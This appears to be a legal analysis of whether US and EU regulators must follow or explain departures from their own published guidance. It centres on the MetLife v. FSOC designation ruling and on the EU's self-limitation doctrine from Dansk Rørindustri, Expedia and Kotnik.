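The Supreme Court has not decided whether the change-in-position doctrine applies to guidance. In a footnote in *Wages*, Alito explained that the Court had traditionally applied the doctrine when an agency abandoned a position it had taken "in a more formal setting". The Court had applied it to a policy statement in *Regents*, but that statement set up a standardised process for reviewing individual cases, which made it resemble formal decision-making. Neither party in *Wages* argued that guidance fell outside the doctrine, so the Court assumed "without deciding" that the doctrine applied, and an agency in a future case can still argue that it does not.

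Lower courts have mostly continued to treat guidance as if it counts. The D.C. Circuit's *HMO Louisiana, Inc. v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026) concerned the federal Medicare agency's star ratings for private health plans, which affect how much the agency pays them. An insurer had merged two of its contracts and persuaded the agency to count some data from the one that disappeared. The rating stayed at three and a half stars. The insurer then worked out that it would do better without the data and sued, arguing among other things that the agency had changed its method without explanation.

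Judge Florence Pan repeated the Supreme Court's footnote but wrote that her court requires a reasoned explanation when an agency departs from "a settled practice or publicly articulated policy". Published guidance on designation seems to fit that description. However, the insurer lost because the agency had never considered the question before and so had no policy to change. The court did not have to decide whether guidance would have been enough to require an explanation.

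A trial court in Washington gave a firmer answer in June 2026, in *Oregon Environmental Council v. IRS*. Wind and solar developers could claim certain tax credits only if they began construction in time. For years, notices from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had let them prove this either by doing physical work or by spending five per cent of the project's cost. After an executive order from President Trump, the IRS issued a new notice that removed the five per cent test, despite warnings from people who had relied on the old rule. According to Federal Tax Procedure's *D.C. District Court Vacates IRS Notice Limiting Test for Clean Energy Credit* (2026), the court held that the agency had "actively invited" reliance by repeatedly restating its earlier approach, and had failed to justify the change. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Federal Court Vacates IRS Guidance Limiting Grandfathering Safe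 Harbor* notes that the IRS had offered a single paragraph of explanation. The court cancelled the notice for everyone, about four weeks before the deadline for starting construction.

This is good authority for firms because both the old and new positions appeared in IRS notices. But it is one trial judge's decision, and other judges in Washington do not have to follow it.

The IRS manual had described other agencies' requests for taxpayers' addresses alone as invalid, but in April 2025 the IRS agreed on a procedure for giving immigration officers the addresses of people under criminal investigation. Immigrant groups argued that it had changed its reading of the tax code without explaining why. In *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* (2026), the D.C. Circuit refused to block the agreement for the time being. It considered the agreement a non-binding policy statement, which courts generally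 cannot review because it has no legal consequences of its own. It also read the tax code as permitting the disclosures, so an explanation from the IRS would have been a "useless formality". Since *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, a court that has settled what a statute means does not need to hear why the agency changed its reading.

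Shaw argues that *Centro* applies only to the interpretation of statutes and that agencies must still explain changes in how they use discretion. That seems right, and the distinction matters for designation. A firm would have a weak case for challenging a regulator's new reading of a statutory term if the court thought that reading correct. It would have a much stronger case if the statute let the regulator choose how to weigh a list of factors and the regulator changed the weighting without saying so. A designation also places legal duties on a named firm, so a court is unlikely to treat it as just a statement of policy.

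### When a rival got a different answer

A firm may also complain that a regulator treated a competitor differently, for example by designating one data-centre company but not another of the same size with the same customers, without any visible change of policy. Courts can treat this as arbitrary too if the agency gives no reason for the difference. In the Oregon case, according to Mondaq, the judge also faulted the IRS for not justifying why it treated wind and solar more harshly than other zero-emission technologies that qualified for the same credits.

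An agency that treats a firm differently from its rival has to give a reason, and it can usually find one. Few firms are identical, and a test with many factors will nearly always include one on which two firms differ. But courts judge a decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time, which helps the firm. If the agency didn't mention the rival then, its lawyers normally can't supply a distinction later.

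A pattern of results is weaker evidence than a direct comparison. The e-cigarette companies pointed out that FDA had rejected every application for flavoured products until well after it rejected theirs, and they suspected that it was secretly applying the "fatal flaw" memorandum. FDA denied that the memorandum had influenced its decisions at all. The Supreme Court presumed that officials had behaved properly and would have needed strong evidence of bad faith to question the denial.

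### Does the rule punish agencies for publishing?

Krent finds three reasons why courts police inconsistency: an agency's own rule gives judges a standard to apply, consistency makes agencies respect the rule of law, and it protects people who relied on the rule. Without a rule to apply, courts may decline to review an agency's decision at all. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row asked FDA to act against the drugs used in lethal injections, which nobody had tested for that purpose. The Supreme Court held that it could not review FDA's refusal, because choosing enforcement priorities involves a complicated balancing of factors that the agency understands better than courts do.

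Krent thought that holding agencies to their own rules could backfire. Agencies might withdraw their rules, or stop issuing them, to avoid judicial review. They might also keep following outdated policies, and judges might impose their own reading of a rule in the name of enforcing it.

These objections are stronger against making an agency obey its rules than against making it explain a change. After *Fox*, an agency can drop an outdated policy whenever it likes, as long as it states that it is changing course and gives its reasons, which it presumably already knows. FDA could have told applicants that it no longer thought marketing plans could save a weak application and explained why, which would have taken much less work than defending its failure to do so in the Supreme Court.

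An agency can still lose even if it changes its policy openly and gives reasons. The IRS and the Department of Homeland Security did not hide their changes of policy, but both lost because they had paid too little attention to how people relied on the old policies. Once people have planned around a document, the agency has to study what they did and consider less disruptive ways to change course. This takes the most work for guidance that an agency has repeated for years and that firms have come to trust, which is also the most useful kind.

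*Wages* suggests that an agency can keep its freedom to change course by publishing noncommittal guidance, rather than none at all. FDA won on the points where its guidance was noncommittal, but had more difficulty defending its treatment of marketing plans, where the guidance had been definite. A cautious agency lawyer would probably advise hedging every sentence. FSOC had been more specific about how it would designate non-bank firms, so in *MetLife v. FSOC* the insurer could compare its designation with the published guidance.

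## What happened when a US designation departed from its own guidance?

On 30 March 2016, in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (FSOC), Judge Rosemary Collyer cancelled the designation of MetLife, one of the largest American insurers. Her main reason was that FSOC had departed from its own guidance in two places without admitting or explaining it. FSOC had published the guidance fifteen months before it told MetLife it was under review. It could have changed its position and given reasons, but its lawyers insisted that nothing had changed.

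### The statute and FSOC's guidance

Congress created FSOC in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after a financial crisis in which trouble at non-bank firms had spread through the markets. Most of its voting members run other financial regulators, and the Treasury Secretary chairs it. FSOC can place a non-bank financial company under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, by a two-thirds vote that includes the chair's. The Federal Reserve then sets stricter requirements for the company, including on capital, liquidity and planning for an orderly failure.

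The Act gives two grounds for designation. The distress test is met if "material financial distress" at the company could threaten US financial stability. The activities test is met if the nature, size or interconnectedness of the company's activities could pose the same threat. FSOC designated MetLife under the distress test only.

Congress also listed ten factors for FSOC to consider, including how much the company has borrowed, its links with other large financial firms, its reliance on short-term funding and how closely other agencies already regulate it. FSOC must also consider any other "risk-related" factors it thinks appropriate. The Act does not define a threat to financial stability or weight the factors.

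The Act is also unclear about whether FSOC has to consider how likely the company is to get into trouble. Under a literal reading of the distress test, FSOC assumes that the company is in distress and considers what would happen to everyone else, so a very large and very safe company could meet the test. MetLife thought Congress could not have meant that.

FSOC seemed to answer the question in its guidance, which it issued in April 2012 as an appendix to a rule on designation procedures. It sorted the statutory factors into two groups of three categories. It would use size, interconnectedness and substitutability (how easily other firms could take over a company's services) to assess how the company's distress would affect the wider economy. The second group was leverage (borrowing relative to a firm's own funds), liquidity risk and maturity mismatch (reliance on funding that can dry up before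 the firm's assets pay off), and existing regulatory scrutiny. FSOC wrote that these three categories "seek to assess the vulnerability of a nonbank financial company to financial ...".

The guidance also defined the threat. FSOC would find one only if financial markets, or the business of moving money from savers to borrowers, would suffer an impairment "sufficiently severe to inflict significant damage on the broader economy". It described three channels through which one company's distress could do this. Other firms might lose money because they had lent to the company or invested in it (the exposure channel). The company might have to sell assets so fast that prices fell for everyone holding similar ones (the asset liquidation channel). Or the company might stop providing a service that nobody else could supply.

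FSOC set out a three-stage process that it expected "generally" to follow. It would apply the same numerical thresholds to a broad group of companies, study those that stood out, and only then notify a company and examine it in depth.

### How FSOC designated MetLife

FSOC notified MetLife in July 2013 that it had reached the final stage. Over the following year, the company met FSOC's staff twelve times and submitted more than 21,000 pages. FSOC voted for a proposed designation in September 2014, held a hearing in November and made the designation final on 18 December by nine votes to one. Its explanation was about 300 pages long.

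The Federal Reserve had not yet written the requirements for designated insurers, so MetLife knew it would face costly new duties but not what they would be.

Dodd-Frank lets a company challenge its designation in a federal trial court, but the judge can only consider whether the designation was arbitrary and capricious, and must either dismiss the case or order FSOC to rescind the designation. MetLife first argued that it was not eligible for designation. A company has to be predominantly engaged in financial activities, and MetLife claimed that its foreign insurance business, which held more than 30 per cent of its assets, did not count. Collyer readily rejected this argument. MetLife had more success when it compared FSOC's explanation with the guidance.

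### The missing assessment of vulnerability

FSOC considered all six of its categories, unlike the imaginary regulator of data-centre companies, which left out half of its own. It examined MetLife's leverage, funding and existing regulators. But it used all six categories, including the three that it had linked to vulnerability in 2012, only "to assess the potential effects of a company's material financial distress", and never asked how easily MetLife might get into distress.

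Before the designation became final, MetLife complained that FSOC had not assessed how likely the company was to fall into distress. FSOC replied in its explanation that neither Dodd-Frank nor the guidance required it to evaluate the "probability or likelihood" of distress. FSOC said MetLife's vulnerabilities mattered because they affected how the company's distress would spread to other firms.

This reading has some merit. Vulnerability is different from probability. An engineer can say that a bridge is vulnerable to earthquakes without estimating the chance of one. FSOC had written in 2012 that three categories "seek to assess" vulnerability, which describes their purpose. It had not promised a separate step ending in a finding, much less a percentage. FSOC's lawyers also pointed out that the same features make a company more vulnerable and its failure more harmful. A company that has borrowed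 heavily, for example, fails more easily and hurts more lenders when it does. And the distress test in the statute takes distress as given, so FSOC could claim that its approach followed Congress's wording.

In its main brief to the court, the *Final Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2015), MetLife argued that the statute required FSOC to consider vulnerability, that FSOC had violated its own rule and guidance by refusing to do so, and that FSOC had assumed a worse kind of distress than its own definition covered. The judge needed only the argument about the guidance.

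Collyer thought FSOC had plainly intended one group of categories to assess a company before it became distressed, and the other to assess the effect of that distress on the country. She saw no reason to divide the six categories if they all served the same purpose, and she called FSOC's later position "undeniably inconsistent" with that division.

She was less convincing in finding that FSOC had promised to assess the likelihood of distress. She relied on FSOC's statement that highly leveraged and lightly regulated companies "are more likely to be more vulnerable to financial distress", and took the words "more likely" as the commitment. But the sentence is about how likely such companies are to be vulnerable, which is not quite the same as how likely they are to fail. Better evidence appears only in her account of the facts. There she quotes FSOC's statement that the thresholds in the opening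 stage would measure a company's "susceptibility" to distress as well as the potential for that distress to spread, though even this falls short of a promise to calculate a probability.

MetLife could still win without that promise. Even if FSOC was right that assessing vulnerability does not require estimating likelihood, it still had to assess vulnerability in some way, and it had declared that none of its categories did so. A company reading the guidance in 2013 would have expected FSOC to consider how sound the company was. MetLife had prepared its submissions on that basis. The judge mentioned this as a form of reliance but did not base her decision on it.

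#### "Our position has been consistent"

At the hearing in February 2016, FSOC's lawyer told the judge that if the council had changed its position, it had explained why: the analysis MetLife wanted would impose an "unduly high and falsely precise" standard. That sounds like a good reason, since nobody can predict the failure of a large insurer with much accuracy, and a regulator might sensibly prefer to concentrate on the damage a failure would do.

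The argument failed for several reasons. FSOC had not made it in its briefs, so the judge considered it waived, but she addressed it anyway. The quoted words came from a part of FSOC's explanation about what the statute required. FSOC discussed the guidance only on the next page, where it denied any departure. At the same hearing, its lawyer also insisted that the council had not changed its position.

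FSOC was therefore asking the court to accept that it had explained a change it said had never happened. Collyer could not begin the *Fox* analysis because FSOC had never compared its new policy with its old one.

It is not clear why FSOC refused to concede that it had departed from its guidance. Conceding this would have been awkward because FSOC had already made the designation and would have had to show that its original explanation contained the reasons for the departure. By the hearing, it was probably too late to adopt the better argument.

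### The missing estimate of harm

FSOC's other departure was from its definition of a threat. Under its guidance, it had to find that MetLife's distress would impair the financial system severely enough to do significant damage to the economy. According to the judge, it had added up how much money other firms had at stake in MetLife and assumed that the impairment and damage would follow.

Investors held $30.6 billion of securities backed by MetLife's funding agreements, which are contracts under which an insurer takes in money and repays it with interest. FSOC wrote that if MetLife got into trouble, these investors "could sustain losses". It did not estimate how much they would lose, which of them would get into difficulty, or how that would affect the markets. FSOC used the same phrase throughout its analysis of the exposure channel.

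MetLife objected that FSOC should have reduced its figures by $48.7 billion to reflect collateral, the assets that MetLife's counterparties could keep if MetLife failed to pay. A lender who holds good collateral may lose little or nothing. FSOC answered that lenders would sell the collateral, which would lower prices and hurt other holders of the same assets. In its view, collateral reduced the risk through the exposure channel only by increasing it through the asset liquidation channel.

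This is a reasonable point about how crises spread, and something like it happened in 2008. But as Collyer noted, FSOC did not estimate the losses through either channel. If collateral moved the danger from one channel to the other, counting the full amount in both was also odd.

FSOC also wrote in its defence that its totals were not estimates of expected losses, and that it used them to judge how interconnected MetLife was and to compare it with other institutions. The guidance gives this some support. The measures FSOC had said it expected to consider under the exposure channel included total assets, total debt and derivative liabilities, which are gross figures. A company reading the list would not necessarily have expected FSOC to model anyone's losses.

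The judge replied that FSOC was applying the wrong test. Interconnectedness alone might justify a designation under the activities test, but FSOC had chosen the distress test, which requires a causal link between the company's distress and significant damage to the economy. She accepted that regulators must make predictions, but wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction".

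The judge described this as another unexplained change of policy, which seems a bit strained. FSOC claimed to apply its existing definition of a threat but produced too little evidence that MetLife met it. Courts can set aside a decision for that reason even without guidance, but here the guidance gave the judge a standard to measure the evidence against. "Threat to financial stability" could mean almost anything, so without the guidance a judge would have struggled to hold that 300 pages of analysis had failed to show one. Because FSOC had specified significant damage to the broader economy, she could check whether its explanation showed such damage and report that it did not.

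In a separate ruling, she also held that FSOC should have considered what designation would cost MetLife.

### The appeal that nobody decided

FSOC appealed to the D.C. Circuit, which heard argument in October 2016. The judges had not ruled when the administration changed, and the Treasury's new leadership was much less keen to designate companies. In January 2018 FSOC and MetLife jointly asked the court to dismiss the appeal, and it did. MetLife stayed free of designation, and no appeals court decided whether the trial judge had read the guidance correctly.

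FSOC then began to rewrite the guidance. It has changed its position on likelihood twice and has proposed a third change. The proposal, published in the Federal Register (2026), includes a history of the earlier versions.

| Version | Does FSOC assess how likely distress is? | What counts as a threat? | What did FSOC write about changing or departing from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | It assesses "vulnerability", which FSOC later denied meant likelihood | Impairment severe enough to do "significant damage" to the economy | It expects "generally" to follow the three-stage process |
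| 2019 | Yes, when it weighs the benefits of designation | Impairment sufficient to do "severe damage" to the economy | It will not amend the guidance without notice and comment |
| 2023 | No | Anything that could "substantially impair" how well the financial system supports the economy | The same promise covers the guidance, but not the separate document with this definition |
| 2026 (proposed) | Yes, but it need not find distress reasonably likely | Impairment sufficient to do "severe damage" to the economy | The document is not a binding rule, but FSOC must acknowledge and explain a departure |

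#### 2019: more steps before a designation

In March 2019 FSOC promised in its regulations not to amend or rescind the guidance without public notice and a chance to comment, as if the guidance were a legislative rule. In FSOC's view, the Administrative Procedure Act did not require this. But because the promise is in a regulation, the Accardi doctrine requires FSOC to keep it while the regulation stands. A future council can still replace the guidance after notice and comment.

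In December 2019 FSOC replaced the 2012 guidance. It would now look first at risky activities across the financial system and ask existing regulators to deal with them. It would consider designating a single company only if that did not work, which it expected to happen "only in rare instances". Before designating a company, it would compare the expected benefits with the expected costs, and its assessment of the benefits would include how likely the company was to fall into material financial distress. It also raised the threshold for a threat from significant to severe damage.

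These commitments went well beyond what MetLife had asked the court to enforce. FSOC now used the word "likelihood", which ended the argument over whether "vulnerability" included it. FSOC had also created more steps that a company could accuse it of skipping. But the criteria became less numerical in one respect, because FSOC replaced the three-stage process and its uniform thresholds with a two-stage process that begins with a preliminary analysis of both quantitative and qualitative information.

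#### 2023: likelihood comes out

In November 2023, under the Biden administration, FSOC reversed most of this. It no longer promised to try an activities-based approach before considering a designation, and it removed the cost-benefit analysis and the assessment of likelihood. It said that no longer prioritizing the activities-based approach would help it respond to threats whatever their source. The new guidance took effect on 16 January 2024, according to FSOC's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023).

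FSOC also moved its explanation of how it analyses risk into a separate document, the Analytic Framework. There it interpreted a threat to financial stability as anything that could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support the economy. FSOC considers this a lower threshold than severe damage to the economy. The framework lists types of vulnerability, including "destabilizing activities", a category FSOC has since criticised as poorly defined and circular.

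Because the framework is separate from the guidance in the appendix to FSOC's regulations, FSOC's promise to allow public comment doesn't cover it, and FSOC can change it without seeking comment. A company that wants to hold FSOC to its definition of a threat is therefore relying on the less protected document. If a court applied inconsistency review to the framework, FSOC would still have to explain a departure from it, but rewriting the definition beforehand would be much easier.

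A company designated under the 2023 guidance could not repeat MetLife's complaint about vulnerability in the same form, because FSOC had dropped the likelihood assessment openly and after public comment. The company would have to argue that the statute requires one, an argument that MetLife also made but the court never decided. It could still argue that FSOC's evidence did not meet the published definition of a threat, although the lower threshold would make that argument harder to win.

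#### 2026: likelihood goes back in

On 25 March 2026 FSOC voted unanimously to propose another replacement, which the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) describes as largely a return to the 2019 version. FSOC published it on 30 March, exactly ten years after the MetLife ruling. The firm notes that the cost-benefit analysis and the likelihood assessment are consistent with that ruling.

FSOC now describes in some detail how it would assess the likelihood of a company's distress. It might use market prices, accounting data, academic models and the history of similar companies that had failed, and it would assume a period of stress in the financial industry and a weak economy. It would quantify the likelihood where it could. But it states in the Federal Register notice that it "will not seek to determine" that a company's distress is reasonably likely, because the failure of financial companies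 is so unpredictable.

That is close to what FSOC's lawyers told the judge in 2016 about false precision. FSOC has accepted a duty to assess the likelihood of failure but declined to let the result alone decide anything. A company could go to court if FSOC left out the assessment. It would find it much harder to challenge a designation made despite a low assessed risk of failure, unless the benefits failed to justify the costs. FSOC asked the public what likelihood should be enough for it to take a case further, so it had evidently not settled the question.

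The other criteria are more detailed than in 2012 but not much more definite. FSOC lists seven types of vulnerability and four channels through which risk can spread, then adds that any evaluation will be "highly fact-specific" and that it may consider other factors. It would also tell a company early what the company or its regulators could do to avoid designation, and would generally expect them to fix a serious risk within 180 days. This could help a company more than a right to sue afterwards.

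FSOC is unusually frank about its freedom to depart from this guidance. It says the document "is not a binding rule" and that it may consider relevant factors case by case. But it also accepts, citing *Fox*, that if it departed from the process, it would have to give a reasoned explanation and acknowledge the change. A company's lawyers could quote that concession against it, and a future FSOC would have trouble arguing that the change-in-position doctrine does not cover its guidance.

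FSOC says the guidance is not binding "except to the extent" that it sets out rules of organization, procedure or practice. A company might argue under the Accardi doctrine that a promised notice or consultation is a rule of procedure, and perhaps that the likelihood assessment is one too. FSOC would reply that the assessment is part of its analysis. The courts have not settled how to distinguish procedure from analysis, and both sides would find some support in the older cases.

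### Which version applies in late 2026?

The 2023 guidance still seems to apply. FSOC took comments on its proposed March revisions until 14 May 2026. In July, *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by CIGFO, a council of the inspectors general who oversee financial agencies, examined the 2023 process and described the March revisions as a proposal. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026), FSOC heard a presentation on the comments on 15 July and planned to "continue to work toward finalizing the guidance".

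FSOC met again on 29 September. The Treasury's summary of that meeting, reprinted as *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), mentions votes on the budget and the previous minutes but none on the guidance. Every voting member who took part supported the proposal, but until FSOC adopts a final version, a company facing designation can't use it to demand the likelihood assessment or the cost-benefit analysis, because *Fox* applies to departures from policies and a proposal is not yet a policy.

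A firm designated under the 2023 guidance could still make some use of FSOC's statement that assessing likelihood would improve the accuracy of its decisions. The firm's lawyers would certainly ask why FSOC had designated it without that assessment. They would be questioning whether the decision was reasonable, which would probably embarrass FSOC, but that is not the argument that won MetLife its case.

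### How much weight can the case bear?

MetLife's victory is the clearest American example of a court cancelling a designation because the regulator departed from its own published test. However, a single trial judge decided the case, and other judges, even on the same court, do not have to follow the ruling.

The guidance was also unusually formal. FSOC had put it through notice and comment together with its procedural rule and had never argued in court that it was merely interpretive, so Collyer treated it as the product of rulemaking, whatever its title. Citing a 2015 Supreme Court decision, she added that FSOC would have had to explain a change even to an interpretive rule. But she did not need to decide that point, and the Supreme Court has since left open whether the doctrine applies to guidance. A company relying on a document that an agency had only posted on its website would have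 a weaker case than MetLife did.

The ruling also predates *Loper Bright*, when courts deferred to agencies on unclear statutes. The judge treated the vulnerability assessment as FSOC's reading of Dodd-Frank, but a court today would decide for itself whether the distress test includes how likely distress is. If the court agreed with FSOC that it doesn't, FSOC could cite *Centro* to argue that explaining its departure from the guidance would have been pointless. The company would answer that Dodd-Frank lets FSOC decide how to weigh ten factors, and that the guidance described how FSOC would use that discretion. The company's argument seems stronger, at least on how FSOC grouped and used its categories. It would be weaker if the company claimed that FSOC's earlier reading had fixed the statute's meaning.

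The court also did not ask whether the missing assessment would have changed the result, or require MetLife to prove that it was safe. FSOC did not offer to prove that MetLife was fragile. After *Wages*, an agency in FSOC's position would be more likely to argue harmless error, although the missing assessment was the part of the analysis most likely to favour a well-run insurer.

FSOC might have avoided the ruling on vulnerability by explaining its change openly. It could have written in 2014 that it no longer thought it useful to assess how easily a company might fail, that crises tend to hit firms that had looked safe, and that it would consider only the damage a company's failure would cause. It would have had to consider MetLife's reliance on the earlier approach, but that reliance was fairly modest, since the company had mostly prepared documents. The explanation alone would not have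 preserved the designation, because the judge held that either departure was enough to cancel it and her ruling on costs was independent of both. FSOC would also have needed to estimate the harm, or to say openly that it was lowering its standard for a threat and explain why. It made both changes openly in 2023, almost nine years after it designated MetLife.

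## When does published guidance limit what the European Commission can decide?

EU courts care much less than American ones about how a regulator adopted its guidance. When an EU institution publishes rules on how it will use its discretion, it limits that discretion, whether or not outsiders could comment on the rules. It then needs good reasons to depart from them in a particular case. This is the doctrine of self-limitation, and the leading judgment on it concerns a cartel of pipe makers.

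### The pipe cartel

In the early 1990s, several manufacturers ran a cartel in insulated pipes for district heating, which heats many buildings from a central plant. The Commission fined them under a regulation that required it to consider how serious an infringement was and how long it had lasted. The regulation also capped each fine at 10 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover.

According to the companies, the Commission had for years based cartel fines on sales of the cartelised product in the market concerned, and had never fined more than 10 per cent of those sales. In 1998 it published guidelines under which it would set a basic amount according to the seriousness of the infringement, regardless of those sales, and then adjust it. By then the infringements had ended and the Commission had held its hearings in the case, but it still used the new method.

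In *Dansk Rørindustri and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2005), the Court of Justice rejected the companies' arguments that they had a right to rely on the Commission's old method of setting fines and that the Commission was punishing them retroactively. On reliance, the Court held that companies cannot expect the Commission to keep a policy that it has discretion to change. The Commission may need to raise fines at any time to make competition policy work, and its earlier fines did not commit it to the same level in later cases.

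The case is famous for how the Court of Justice answered the argument about retroactivity. The lower court had rejected the argument because it thought that only the regulation, and not the guidelines, belonged to the legal framework for fines. The Court of Justice said this was wrong. It started from an earlier case about internal measures that affected an institution's own staff. Under that case, the administration did not always have to follow such measures as if they were law, but when it departed from one it had to give reasons consistent with equal treatment.

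The Court thought this applied even more strongly to guidelines aimed at businesses. An institution that publishes such rules and announces that it will apply them "imposes a limit on the exercise of its discretion". If it departs from them, it may breach general principles of law such as equal treatment or the protection of legitimate expectations. Strictly speaking, a company that relies on a guideline must therefore show that the Commission breached one of those principles by departing from it.

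The Court still ruled against the pipe makers. Because the guidelines had legal effects, it treated them as "law" under the ban on retroactive punishment in the European Convention on Human Rights, and asked whether the companies could reasonably have foreseen the change. It decided they could, since businesses with access to legal advice should know that the Commission may raise fines.

In the case that led to the judgment, the Commission had followed its guidelines and the companies objected, so the Court did not have to decide what happens when the Commission ignores its own rules. The Court wrote, rather cautiously, that such rules may produce legal effects "on certain conditions and depending on their content". Lawyers now quote the judgment against the Commission, and later judgments treat the principle as settled.

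The Commission's guidelines bind it, although years of consistent practice do not, because it used the guidelines to announce how it would decide future cases. Its earlier decisions dealt only with the companies involved in each case.

The Court took a similar approach to the Commission's 1996 leniency notice, which offered lower fines to cartel members that cooperated. Because the Commission had written in the notice that companies would rely on it, they could count on the percentage reduction, but not on the size of the fine before the reduction. Two of the pipe makers had come forward while the notice was still a draft, and complained that the final version was less generous. The Court rejected their complaint because they could see that the earlier version was a draft. A company that tried to hold FSOC to its March 2026 proposal would have the same problem.

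### The conditions for self-limitation

The Court has not drawn up a checklist, but *Dansk Rørindustri* and the later cases point to four conditions.

The guidance must be a rule of general application, meaning that it covers a category of cases rather than a single one. The fining guidelines qualified because they set out the Commission's method "generally and abstractly". Past decisions don't qualify, however many there are. The Court held that the Commission did not have to give the pipe makers a particular discount for cooperating just because it had given others that discount before. A letter to one company doesn't qualify either, although the company may be able to rely on it by pleading legitimate expectations. The rule must also be specific enough for a court to tell whether the institution has followed it, so a promise only to consider all relevant factors hardly limits a regulator.

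The institution itself must also have announced that it will apply the rule, so outsiders can't create a limit by writing down how they think it should behave. Publication may not be strictly necessary, because the staff measures from which the Court reasoned were internal, but a company can't easily invoke a rule it has never seen. American courts are less willing to enforce informal documents, and the Seventh Circuit does not generally hold an agency to its internal memoranda.

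The rule has to concern something on which the law leaves the institution a choice, such as the level of fines. The doctrine therefore fits guidance on the use of discretion much better than guidance on what the law means, a distinction van Dam draws.

Finally, the rule has to be compatible with the treaties and with legislation. The Court accepted the fining guidelines because the Commission still based each fine on the seriousness and duration of the infringement and kept to the 10 per cent cap. Because the Commission had applied the guidelines, the Court let the companies challenge them as unlawful, even though the regulation was the formal basis for the fines. A company can therefore challenge guidance applied against it, as well as rely on guidance in its favour.

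The imaginary data-centre regulator's two-step test would meet all four conditions, and the regulator gives no reason in its decision for leaving out the first step.

### What counts as a good reason?

Equal treatment means treating like cases alike unless there is an objective reason not to. Once the Commission has announced a rule for a category of cases, every company in that category has the same claim to it. A company that complains of unequal treatment doesn't have to prove that it read the guidance or spent money because of it. This is an advantage over an argument based on reliance, which the e-cigarette companies had difficulty with in *FDA v. Wages*.

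The Commission can justify departing from its guidance by pointing to something that sets the company apart, as long as it would treat any other company with that feature the same way. It would have more difficulty arguing that it had changed its mind about the rule, because it would then have to stop applying the rule to everyone else too, and the natural place to announce that is the guidance. Nicolas Petit, in *Rebates and Article 102 TFEU*, cites Oana Stefan's book on EU soft law for the view that the Commission can't amend a published test through individual decisions. By contrast, in the United States, the FCC changed its policy on swearing while deciding a case, and won in *FCC v. Fox*.

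The Commission accepts the basic rule in a footnote to its *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), which concern dominant companies. It writes that it may depart from guidelines in individual cases if it gives reasons compatible with equal treatment. It cites *Dansk Rørindustri* and three later judgments, including one about a merger, so it evidently thinks the rule applies beyond fines.

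The Commission also gives one possible reason for departing from its guidance, the need to follow new rulings from the EU courts. That seems fair, because a new ruling changes the law for every company at once. In the main text, the Commission adds that it will develop its practice in light of economic theory and market changes. A company could reasonably reply that the Commission should put a new economic theory into revised guidelines before using it against anyone.

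#### Clauses that reserve a case-by-case assessment

Most guidance explicitly reserves some freedom for the regulator. In the Article 102 guidelines, the Commission writes that it has to apply the general principles to the "particular facts and circumstances of each case", and that it can't give specific guidance for every scenario. The AI Guidelines contain a similar clause.

Such a clause helps the Commission when a case has features that nobody foresaw, because the Commission can say that it never claimed to have a rule for them. If the guidance lists several factors, the clause supports the Commission's freedom to weigh them differently from case to case. The clause also makes it harder for a company relying on legitimate expectations to argue that the Commission gave an unconditional assurance.

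A standard clause in the guidance should not release the Commission from giving reasons. Applying a principle to the facts of a case is different from ignoring it, and a company that complains of a missing step is saying that the Commission did not apply the guidance to its facts at all. If a standard clause were enough, self-limitation would hardly ever apply, because almost any regulator can add one. Petit argues that the courts look at a document's content, not its label, and quotes another scholar, Scott, who warns that "non-binding should not be equated with an absence of (legal) effects".

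Still, the Court of Justice did not base its decision in *Dansk Rørindustri*, or in the later judgments that followed it, *Expedia* and *Kotnik*, on a general clause of this kind. The Commission could argue that a clause on the first page bears on how far it meant to limit itself, much as a disclaimer helped the Legal Services Corporation in *Wilkinson*. That argument would be stronger if the rest of the document were vague than if it set out a definite sequence of steps.

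### National authorities and exceptional cases

Expedia and the French state railway SNCF set up a joint agency to sell train tickets and other travel online. The French competition authority found that the arrangement restricted competition. Expedia replied that the partners' market shares were below the thresholds in the Commission's de minimis notice, which describes agreements too minor to fall under EU competition law.

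In *Expedia*, France's Cour de cassation asked whether a national authority could act against an agreement below the market-share thresholds in the Commission's de minimis notice. The Court of Justice (2012) held that it could if the agreement appreciably restricted competition. The Centre for Competition Policy (2013) found it unsurprising that the notice did not bind the member states. According to JD Supra, the Court confirmed that the notice did bind the Commission, which had limited its own discretion by publishing it.

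Expedia could therefore have relied on the notice against the Commission but not against the French authority, even though both apply the same treaty article. Guidance protects a company best when only the institution that wrote it can take the decision, as when the Commission designates AI models under the AI Act.

The Court also departed from the notice by presuming that an agreement whose object is to restrict competition has an appreciable effect. As Petit explains, the Commission had taken a more lenient line in the notice and had to revise it in 2014. A company that had relied on the earlier line could not have expected the Commission to keep applying it, because the Court had now interpreted the treaty more strictly.

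#### Slovenia's banks

*Kotnik* (2016) concerned a rule that the Commission might have applied too strictly. In 2013 the Bank of Slovenia determined that five banks did not have enough assets to repay their creditors and depositors. The government wanted to support them with public money, which required the Commission's approval under the rules on State aid (subsidies from member states).

In its Banking Communication, the Commission had explained when it would approve state aid to struggling banks. Shareholders and subordinated creditors, who rank behind ordinary creditors if a bank fails, would first have to bear part of the losses. Slovenia changed its law to match, and on 17 December 2013 its central bank ordered measures that included writing off their investments. The Commission approved Slovenia's aid the next day.

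Private investors, among others, complained to Slovenia's Constitutional Court, which asked the Court of Justice whether the communication bound member states. The Court of Justice held that it did not. The communication limited only the Commission, which "as a general rule" had to approve aid that met the published criteria. A member state could still propose aid that did not meet the criteria, and the Commission could approve it in exceptional circumstances.

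The Court reasoned that the Commission cannot use guidelines to give up a discretion that the treaty confers on it. If a state pointed to exceptional circumstances, the Commission had to examine them and give reasons if it refused to make an exception. This did little to help the investors, because although Slovenia could in theory ask for an exception, a government with five failing banks would probably not want to risk a refusal.

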